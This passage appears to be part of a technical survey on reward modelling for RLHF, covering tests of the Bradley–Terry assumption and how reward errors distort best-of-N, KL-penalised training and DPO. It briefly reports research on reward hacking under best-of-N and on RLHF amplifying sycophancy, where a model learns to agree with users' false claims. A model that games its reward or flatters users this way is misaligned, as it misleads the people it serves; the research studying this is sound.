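Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the higher-scored response won. It depends only on which score is higher, so it can't detect a wrong link function. Suppose the noise is Cauchy, and half the held-out pairs have a true gap of 1 and half a gap of 5. With the scaling used earlier to compare links, the better response wins 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 93% at a gap of 5. All the models below rank every pair correctly.

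| Model | Predicted win rates | Accuracy | Loss per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores, Cauchy link | 73%, 93% | 83% | 0.419 |
| True scores, logistic link | 73%, 99% | 83% | 0.472 |
| True scores times 0.58, logistic link | 64%, 95% | 83% | 0.430 |

About four fifths of the logistic model's extra loss arises because its scores are on too large a scale, and shrinking them removes that part. The remaining 0.011 comes from the shape of the curve. Developers should therefore rescale each model's scores on separate data before comparing losses. Detecting a difference of 0.011 four times out of five would take about 1,400 independent labels.

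Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with human choices in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They taught people a game in which a van crosses a grid to reach a destination, with every reward stated in dollars, and then asked them to compare short clips. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could test models of choice without first learning the rewards.

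One model assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip, as Christiano and colleagues did. The other assumed that people judge by regret, which is how far the moves fall short of the best possible play. If one van drives towards its destination and another drives away, at the same cost per step, only the regret model predicts a preference. On 1,812 choices from 50 people, the held-out loss was 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50% for the recorded choice. The regret model predicted the choices better, but we can't tell from the loss alone how much of the remaining loss was due to human inconsistency.

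*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer's model assumes they judge by summed rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead trains people and changes the interface to bring their choices closer to the assumed model. It also notes that the usual way of fine-tuning language models follows from either the regret or the summed-reward assumption, so the distinction may matter less for chatbots than for robots.

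### Plot win rates against the reward gap

The next check is to sort held-out pairs by predicted gap, divide them into bins, and compare how often the higher-scored response won in each bin with how often the model predicted it would. The table shows four departures from Bradley–Terry. It assumes that true gaps of 1, 3 and 5 are equally common and that the model has learned them correctly up to a scale factor, chosen to minimise the loss. Predicted win rates are in brackets.

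| Cause | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy noise | 73% (65%) | 89% (87%) | 93% (96%) |
| 10% of answers random | 71% (66%) | 91% (88%) | 94% (97%) |
| Half the annotators see gaps twice as large, half a third as large | 73% (64%) | 86% (85%) | 92% (95%) |
| Ties forced into coin flips, $\theta=5$ | 64% (67%) | 90% (90%) | 98% (97%) |

If the noise has heavy tails, the better response wins more often than predicted on close pairs and less often on clear ones. Forcing annotators to break ties produces the opposite pattern, because they guess mostly on close pairs. But random answers, or annotators who differ in reliability, produce almost the same pattern as heavy tails. In all three cases, some labels contradict the predicted preference even when the gap is large, and the plot can't show whether all annotators make occasional mistakes or some are always unsure. Overfitting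 can also produce this pattern, since the largest predicted gaps are partly due to chance. Gaussian noise produces a pattern similar to that of forced ties.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) summarises such plots with the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute difference between observed and predicted rates, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The error is about 4 percentage points in the Cauchy row and 1.5 in the forced-ties row. It doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low. On RewardBench 2, the paper found that better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. That benchmark asks for the best of four responses, and the right choice is already settled. It therefore tests whether a model's confidence matches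 how often it is right, not whether a link function describes how people's preferences are divided.

Rescaling a reward model's scores after training can make its calibration look good. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a two-parameter logistic curve to half of a benchmark's pairs and got a calibration error below 3% on the other half. The fitted curve makes the score gaps usable as confidence estimates, but the low error doesn't show that the training likelihood was right.

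*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) uses the observed curve as the link. Like Kallus's first method, the algorithm alternates between fitting a curve that never decreases and refitting the scores. If this doesn't improve predictions on new pairs, the shape of the link probably isn't the main problem. Squared error is a safer measure of those predictions than log-loss, because the learned curve can give an outcome zero probability, which makes the held-out log-loss infinite if that outcome occurs.

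A calibration plot can also look good even when the predictions are wrong, because errors can cancel. In the tax example, if A–B pairs are 1.5 times as common as the others, A and B get equal scores, and the model predicts that each beats C 75% of the time. The real rates are 60% for A and 90% for B, which average 75%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. The A–B pairs have a score gap of zero, so the plot can't check how often the higher-scored response wins. Every prediction is wrong by 10 or 15 points, but none of this error appears in the plot.

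### Test whether log-odds add

Repeated labels on triples of responses can reveal this kind of error. For each triple, $m$ people label each pair, and the developer calculates

$$L=\log\frac{\hat p_{AB}}{1-\hat p_{AB}}+\log\frac{\hat p_{BC}}{1-\hat p_{BC}}-\log\frac{\hat p_{AC}}{1-\hat p_{AC}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed preference share. Under Bradley–Terry, $L$ should be zero apart from sampling error. If the labels are independent, its variance is approximately the sum of $1/\big(m\,p(1-p)\big)$ over the three pairs.

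Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Bradley–Terry predicts that 88% prefer A to C, but the real figure is 80%. Then $L=0.99+0.99-1.39=0.60$, after rounding, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5.07+5.07+6.25}{m}}=\frac{4.05}{\sqrt m}.$$

With 100 labels per pair, the standard error is 0.40, so the departure would be 1.5 standard errors from zero. For a test at the usual 5% significance level to detect it 80% of the time, $L$ has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. That takes about 350 labels per pair, or more than 1,000 for the three pairs in the triple. The departure in the tax example is much larger, with $L$ at 2.20, and detecting it takes only about 32 labels per pair.

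One triple may not be typical, so it is better to spread labels over many. Summing $L^2/\mathrm{Var}(L)$ over the triples combines their departures, and squaring keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling. With 100 triples and 18 labels per pair (5,400 labels in total), the sum would be about 100 under Bradley–Terry, with a standard deviation of about 14, and about 140 if every triple departed as much as this one.

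Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test that can work with as few as two held-out labels per pair. They fit the scores on half the labels and use the other half to estimate the squared error of each predicted preference $q$. If a response wins $z$ of $k$ held-out comparisons, the estimate is

$$\frac{z(z-1)}{k(k-1)}-2q\frac{z}{k}+q^2.$$

When $q$ is 0.75 and a pair has two labels, the estimate is 0.06 for two wins, −0.19 for one win and 0.56 for none. If the true probability is also 0.75, the estimate's average is exactly zero. Makur and Singh add up the estimates and compare the total with totals from simulated data that follow the assumed model.

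They applied the test to Arena votes, repeatedly splitting the data at random. With small groups of chatbots, about 10% of splits exceeded the 95% threshold, but with 21 chatbots about 60% did, for both the logistic and the Gaussian link. This is evidence against both models in the larger group, though the test becomes more sensitive as chatbots are added. The researchers also kept the order in which the answers appeared, so a preference for the first or second position could have contributed to the result.

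If log-odds don't add, the developer still has to check whether another link would fit. Any increasing link shared by all pairs implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, the share preferring A to C must be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares. The tax example violates this, because 60% is below 90%, so no common link can fit it. The 73%, 73%, 80% example satisfies it, so a different link could still fit.

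*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports violations in nearly all the data sets tested, but the choices came from language models, not people. The paper also treats the condition as one that every random utility model satisfies, which is too strong. The Gaussian model that nearly fitted the tax example, with a much wider spread for A, is a random utility model that violates the condition.

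### Break down errors by annotator and batch

A model fitted to pooled data can be right on average but wrong about each annotator. If the network can represent length, the matching condition makes the predicted win rate for longer responses about equal to the observed rate across the whole data set. One annotator's preference for long answers can offset another's dislike of them in that average, so the errors appear only when the developer checks each annotator's data separately.

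Suppose the model predicts that the longer response will win 104 of one annotator's 200 comparisons, but the annotator chooses it 128 times. If $q(1-q)$ averages 0.21, the standard error of the total is $\sqrt{200\times0.21}=6.5$, so the excess of 24 is 3.7 standard errors. If the model were right, the chance that any of 50 annotators would differ from its prediction by more than 3.3 standard errors would be only about one in 20. The same calculation works for other features, such as lists, refusals or the response's position on the screen.

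Doing this by labelling batch can reveal a change in instructions or staff. However, later batches often contain responses from a newer language model, which the reward model may score inaccurately whoever labels them. Including the same 100 pairs in every batch helps to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Refit with a different mix of pairs

The developer can then retrain with more weight on some kinds of pairs. If the likelihood is right and the network is flexible enough, both runs should approach the same scores. If the likelihood is wrong, the order of the scores can change, as it did in the tax example. The weights can depend on the prompt and the pair, but not on which response won, because weighting by the winner would change the preferences being fitted.

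Small changes in order are normal, so the developer needs a baseline from runs that use the original weights but different random seeds and resampled annotators. If reweighting changes the order much more than that, a larger network is worth trying first. If the larger network doesn't remove the shift, that suggests the likelihood fits poorly.

Another option is to keep the data and change the fitting method. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) studies a spectral method, which calculates scores from a random walk between items. The paper shows that a departure from Bradley–Terry on the order of $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of items, can be enough for the method's ranking to differ from the Borda count. With many items, even a fairly small departure can therefore change the ranking.

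### Whether people repeat their own choices

Annotators can be inconsistent even when Bradley–Terry holds. Someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time will give the same answer twice only 61% of the time.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, this means they had an 80% chance of choosing the response they usually prefer. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Bradley–Terry predicts a difference in this direction, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of 11 points even if all the labels are independent.

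In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't record a preference. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, for nearly identical items that the same person had rated on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted ratings that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
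| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |
| Mean difference, all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by at least 58 on average to produce a mean of 23.7. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs with identical text differed by only 35 on average. The researchers judged that 25 of those 44 reflected no real preference and that in another 14 the annotators had constructed one on the spot. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

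In PluriHarms, 17% of ratings for differently worded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. The limits of the scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

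The study also collected ratings, not comparisons. A person who scores everything 20 points lower on a second day would count as inconsistent but would still choose the same response from each pair. The study is a good reason to include repeated items in new data sets, but we can't use it to estimate what share of comparison labels is meaningless.

### Estimating win rates without a score model

A developer who finds that Bradley–Terry doesn't fit can estimate win rates without it. Frauen and colleagues do this for leaderboards with a method called DMLRank. Any machine-learning method, or a language model acting as judge, first estimates $\mu_{jk}(x)$, the probability that people prefer model $j$'s answer to model $k$'s on prompt $x$. These probabilities don't have to come from scores. A chosen formula $F$ then turns them into one score per model, averaged over prompts:

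$$\theta=\mathbb{E}\,[\,F(\mu(X))\,].$$

The formula can be the least-squares fit to log-odds mentioned earlier or the Borda count. Another choice is Rank Centrality, which imagines a rater who keeps switching between models and moves more often to the ones people prefer. A model's score is the share of time the rater spends on it. On the tax figures, the three formulas disagree:

| Summary | A | B | C |
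|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fit to log-odds | 0.27 | 0.60 | −0.87 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

If the Bradley–Terry model held, all three would give the same ranking. The win rates no longer depend on a score model, but the analyst still has to choose what the ranking should measure.

Errors in the estimated probabilities also bias the scores, so Frauen and colleagues add a correction based on human labels. In the simplest case, if a judge predicts a 70% win rate for a model and people prefer that model 62% of the time on a random sample of prompts, the correction subtracts 8 points. For this to work, every pair of models must have some chance of getting a label on every kind of prompt. For a given prompt, whether a label exists also can't depend on what the label would have been. This second condition fails if voters tend to leave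 without voting when they have no clear preference.

DMLRank ranks a fixed list of language models that each answer many prompts. A reward model has to score new responses that nobody has compared, so it needs some assumption that links one response to another. DMLRank is therefore more useful for checking a reward model's average scores for different language models than for replacing the reward model.

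### What comparisons cannot reveal

A likelihood can pass every check and still fail to capture how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, annotator identifiers could show that a minority firmly disagrees with the majority, but not whether that minority values the information at 10 or at 100.

Knox and colleagues give an example where the missing information reverses the goal. The van should reach its destination quickly if it loses 1 point per step, but should never arrive if it gains 1 point per step. The second reward is 2 points higher at every step, which raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount. Under the summed-reward model, both rewards therefore predict the same preferences between such clips, and no number of these comparisons can distinguish them.

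Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators understand the question. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Their residuals would show that they differ, but not whether they disagree about values or only about what the word means. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria. Doing this before changing the loss could show whether the instructions need rewriting.

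## What a distorted reward does when it is optimised

The harm from a reward error depends on how the developer optimises the reward. Errors that keep responses in the right order, such as the shrinkage from forced ties, don't affect some methods but badly distort the results of others. Errors that change the order, as in the tax example, distort the results of every method that relies on the scores.

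### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derive how likely each response is to come out on top. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random sample scores below $y$. If no single response is very common, then

$$\pi_{\text{bon}}(y)\approx N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

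Best-of-$N$ sampling with $N=10$ makes the best response 10 times as likely as it would be in a single sample, and a median response about 50 times less likely. The scores affect these probabilities only through $F$, the fraction of responses that score no higher, which depends only on their order. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to preferences with Cauchy noise can shrink a reward gap of 10 to 3.4, but best-of-$N$ still selects the same response because the order is unchanged.

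For the same reason, scoring a worse answer slightly above a better one does as much harm as scoring it far above. Suppose the starting model writes the tax answers A, B and C equally often. A is better than B, but the fitted reward scores B 0.15 higher, so best-of-10 sampling picks B 98% of the time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-N is an optimal way to raise the win rate if the developer tunes $N$ well, but that it remains open to reward hacking as $N$ grows.

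### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt, we can rewrite that objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Only the last KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. Its odds of writing A rather than B are

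$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 1 in favour of response A over response B multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Forcing annotators to break ties could shrink that gap to 0.58, which multiplies the odds by only about 330. If the starting model writes B 1,000 times as often as A, training on the true gap makes it write A about 22 times as often as B, but training on the shrunken gap leaves B about three times as common as A, even though the reward model ranks them correctly.

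If every gap shrank to 58% of its true size, lowering $\beta$ to 0.058 would correct for this completely. Developers tune $\beta$ by experiment anyway, so they might make this correction without knowing that the gaps had shrunk. But the bias from forced ties is uneven, and it reduces a gap of 3 to 2.15, which is 72% of its true size. With $\beta=0.058$, a true gap of 1 has the right effect, but a true gap of 3 makes the odds roughly 1,000 times too large.

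Shrinkage that differs between prompts causes the same problem. In the section on graded comparisons, cautious graders halved the learned reward gaps between stories. Halving $\beta$ would correct for this on story prompts, but on all other prompts a gap of 1 would then multiply the odds by 485 million instead of 22,000. A separate $\beta$ for each kind of prompt would work if the developer knew how much the gaps had shrunk for each kind.

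The size of the gaps between scores also affects how fast training goes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the scores given to the starting model's responses. Dividing every score by 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time 100-fold. Rescaling the scores fixes that, but it doesn't help much if the reward model scores gibberish far below sensible answers and gives all good answers nearly the same score, because the starting model rarely writes gibberish and $v$ stays small. In a simplified setting where every response has its own parameter, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward more slowly than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly.

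Optimising even a correct Bradley–Terry reward can overemphasise small improvements. Suppose 99% of people prefer one response to a standard answer, and 99.9% prefer a second response to the same answer. The second response's reward is then 2.3 higher than the first's. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that optimisation with $\beta=1$ multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, although people might hardly notice the difference between them. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 10 billion. They replace the reward with $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, which is almost flat above a reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ and reduces the two factors to about 1.01 and 1.1.

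The transformation isn't linear, so its effect depends on the reference score for each prompt. For helpfulness, the reference score was set near the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the original reward at the same KL divergence. One of the two judges was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the original reward model's errors.

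The exponential also lets rare mistakes have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the starting model is equally likely to correct it or agree with it. The reward model scores every correction 1 and every agreeing response 0, except for one agreeing response in 1,000 that it mistakenly scores 2. With $\beta=1$, training lowers the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 27%. With $\beta=0.1$, it raises the share to 96%, nearly all of it from the rare response. Comparing average scores would not reveal this, because agreement averages only 0.002 and correction averages 1.

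### When DPO cannot represent the reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the policy formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant},$$

so every language model implies a reward, and DPO fits that implied reward to the comparisons. If the language model can produce any distribution over responses, DPO has the same optimum as training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

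Real language models can't produce every distribution. Gopalan and colleagues prove that in this case DPO projects the true reward onto the rewards that the language model can represent, using the same weighted KL divergence that defines the best-fitting reward. In their example, described earlier, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, but the language model can only represent rewards of the form $(\alpha,-\alpha,0)$.

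In this example, DPO can also make the model worse than it started. The starting model writes each response a third of the time, for an average reward of 1. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO matches the gap between those two and sets $\alpha=1$. The table shows the resulting models for $\beta=1$.

| Model | First response (reward 1) | Second (reward 2) | Third (reward 0) | Average reward |
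|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Two-stage training | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |
| AuxDPO | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |

Two-stage training uses the same limited language model, but a separate reward model can learn the scores 1, 2 and 0. Reinforcement learning then can't reduce the average reward, because the starting model has a KL penalty of zero and any model that scores higher on the full objective must have a higher average reward. This holds only if the reward model is accurate, which it can't be in the tax example.

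AuxDPO, the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable correction $\delta(y)$ to each implied reward. The corrections absorb the part of the true reward that the language model can't represent. To stop them from absorbing everything, the method requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=0,$$

which means that the corrections, treated as rewards, wouldn't move the starting model in any direction. In the example, this makes the first two corrections equal. Corrections of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 with $\alpha=-0.5$ then reproduce the true rewards exactly, whatever the mix of pairs. The researchers prove that AuxDPO approaches the two-stage result when $\beta$ is large. With $\beta=1$, it moves in the right direction but not as far.

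They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. It isn't clear that the theory explains this gain. The model has far more weights than the data set has responses. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, DPO can already represent any small rewards for them, and AuxDPO's corrections must be zero to satisfy its constraint exactly. In practice, AuxDPO replaces the exact constraint with a penalty, and the gain may come from that looser version.

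Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a different problem in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. If the starting model favours the rejected response by a factor of more than $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the true reward gap, the optimal model still favours it. This happens under both DPO and two-stage training, because the KL penalty outweighs people's preference. They argue that the two methods then optimise different objectives, but the policy formula still holds, so both reach the same result with unlimited data and a flexible language model. They propose adding a constraint that pushes the model to favour the preferred response.

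Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that two-stage training, DPO and an online version of DPO can outperform one another, depending on whether the reward model, the language model or both are too restricted. They also construct a case with a sparse true reward where two-stage training needs far fewer samples than DPO.

### How far a small error in the human model can spread

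Nobody has a perfect model of human judgment, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where a person performs a task and the learner infers the reward that best explains the person's actions.

Their first result is that, when actions are continuous, the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half of the largest possible value even if the real and assumed behaviour are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, in every situation and for every possible reward. The error has no upper limit if the reward's parameters are unbounded.

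The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data set. Suppose the assumed model spreads probability evenly over actions from 0 to 1, and the real behaviour has a spike, a millionth wide and 100 times as high, around one observed action. The spike holds only 0.01% of the probability, so the KL divergence is below 0.0004, but the spike makes the observed action 100 times as likely. An adversary can choose which reward best explains the data by adding such spikes for some rewards and not others. Real people are unlikely to have spikes exactly at the observed actions.

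The second result rules out such spikes with two conditions. The data must single out one true reward, and the log-probability of every action must curve downwards as the reward's parameters change, with curvature of at least $c$, in both the real behaviour and the assumed model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{real behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed model})\big],$$

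where $\theta^*$ holds the true parameters, $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones, and $s$ ranges over the situations the person actually encounters. The bound is linear in the *squared* error, so halving the guaranteed distance from the true reward takes a model with a quarter of the KL divergence.

The same reasoning applies to a single pair under Bradley–Terry. The curvature of the loss at a gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is small when the gap is large. The loss at the true gap exceeds the minimum by exactly the KL divergence between the real preference probability and the one Bradley–Terry predicts. The table shows how far apart the true and fitted gaps can be at a KL divergence of 0.01 if both stay within a given limit.

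| Limit on the gap | Curvature $c$ | Largest error in the gap | Largest error in the odds, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.32 | 24 times |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.67 | 780 times |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1.73 | 34 million times |

If a reward model predicts preferences with only a small error, its rewards are guaranteed to be fairly accurate when two responses are close in quality, but they may be far off when one is much better than the other. Optimisation with a weak KL penalty then magnifies any remaining error.

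Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in two kinds of game. In three grid worlds, the unknown reward was the value of reaching a goal, and the simulated players either underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, the unknown was the landing pad's position, and the simulated pilots either misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning the game. In each case, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the reward.

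They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The reward error fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation. This is encouraging, but the error had to be small at the end because the imitation also served as the true behaviour. The unknown reward was also a single number in every game, so there was little scope for the conflicts between pairs that caused problems in the tax example.

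Large errors in the human model can do more harm. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could give a worse estimate of the reward than ignoring the person's behaviour. A learner that knew the type of bias, but not its exact strength, still did better than one that assumed noise. The paper also found that a biased person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, provided the learner models the bias correctly. Similarly, an annotator who compares two responses and never makes a mistake shows which one is better but not by how much.

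### What random label errors do

Random mistakes in the labels are a different problem from a wrong likelihood. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labellers and compared 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Smaller models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised against the smaller models, either by best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples or by reweighting samples according to the policy formula, and measured the gain in the large model's score.

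Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. Without enough comparisons, a looser KL limit therefore brings no further gain and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. Data also has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

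The table shows how much of the variation in the best gain the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained ($R^2$), both for clean labels and for labels with the Bradley–Terry noise mentioned earlier. That noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

| Size of the small model | Best-of-N, clean labels | Best-of-N, noisy labels | Reweighting, clean labels | Reweighting, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.947 |
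| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.953 |

The curve still fits well with a third of the labels changed, but $R^2$ measures how well it matches the shape of the growth, not how much the noise reduced the gain. The result also does not test misspecification, because the noise followed the same Bradley–Terry model that the training loss assumed. If all pairs were equally hard, an error rate of 33.6% would correspond to a reward gap of 0.68, and more labels would average such errors out.

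### Giving up the scalar score

A developer could avoid some of these problems by training a general preference model, which predicts which of two responses people will prefer without scoring either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) justifies such models by citing cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The models can also help when there are no cycles. In the tax example, a general model could reproduce all three percentages, and Nash learning, which trains on these predictions, would choose A.

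The extra freedom of a general preference model can make its estimates less accurate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) considers a case where scalar rewards do describe the true preferences, with $m$ responses and $n$ labels for every pair. A general model that estimates each pair separately uses only that pair's $n$ labels, while a reward model combines all the comparisons involving each response. The upper bound on the worst error is larger for the general model by a factor of order $\sqrt m$. With 20 responses and 100 labels per pair, the bound is 21 percentage points for the general model and 8 for the reward model, at 95% confidence. Optimisation favours responses that the model overrates, so larger errors give it more to exploit.

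The researchers call the argument heuristic, and a comparison of upper bounds doesn't prove that the actual errors differ. They do differ in this example, where the standard error for a nearly even pair is 5 points when the model estimates the pair separately and 1.6 points when it pools the comparisons. But the example assumes that scalar rewards are correct. In the tax example, a scalar model is off by 14 points on every pair however many labels it has, while the standard error of a separate estimate falls below 14 points after about a dozen labels per pair. Neural preference models also share weights between pairs, so they pool more information than the example allows.

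The paper's experiments show that preference models make errors that a search can find. The average prediction of five models picked the wrong response in 24.3% of new comparisons, as judged by a language model, and in 40.6% of the tenth of comparisons where the five disagreed most. The researchers then trained two language models against each other, one to write responses that the five models would agree about and the other to write alternatives that would divide them. Comparisons that were both highly divisive and wrongly predicted rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of those generated. Wrong predictions overall fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, so the search made errors easier to spot rather than more frequent. The experiments didn't include a scalar reward model, so they don't show whether preference models or scalar reward models are easier to exploit.

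A scalar reward is probably the safer choice when each pair has one label and departures from additivity are small, as in the Arena votes. A general preference model becomes more attractive when repeated labels show large departures that a bigger reward model can't remove.
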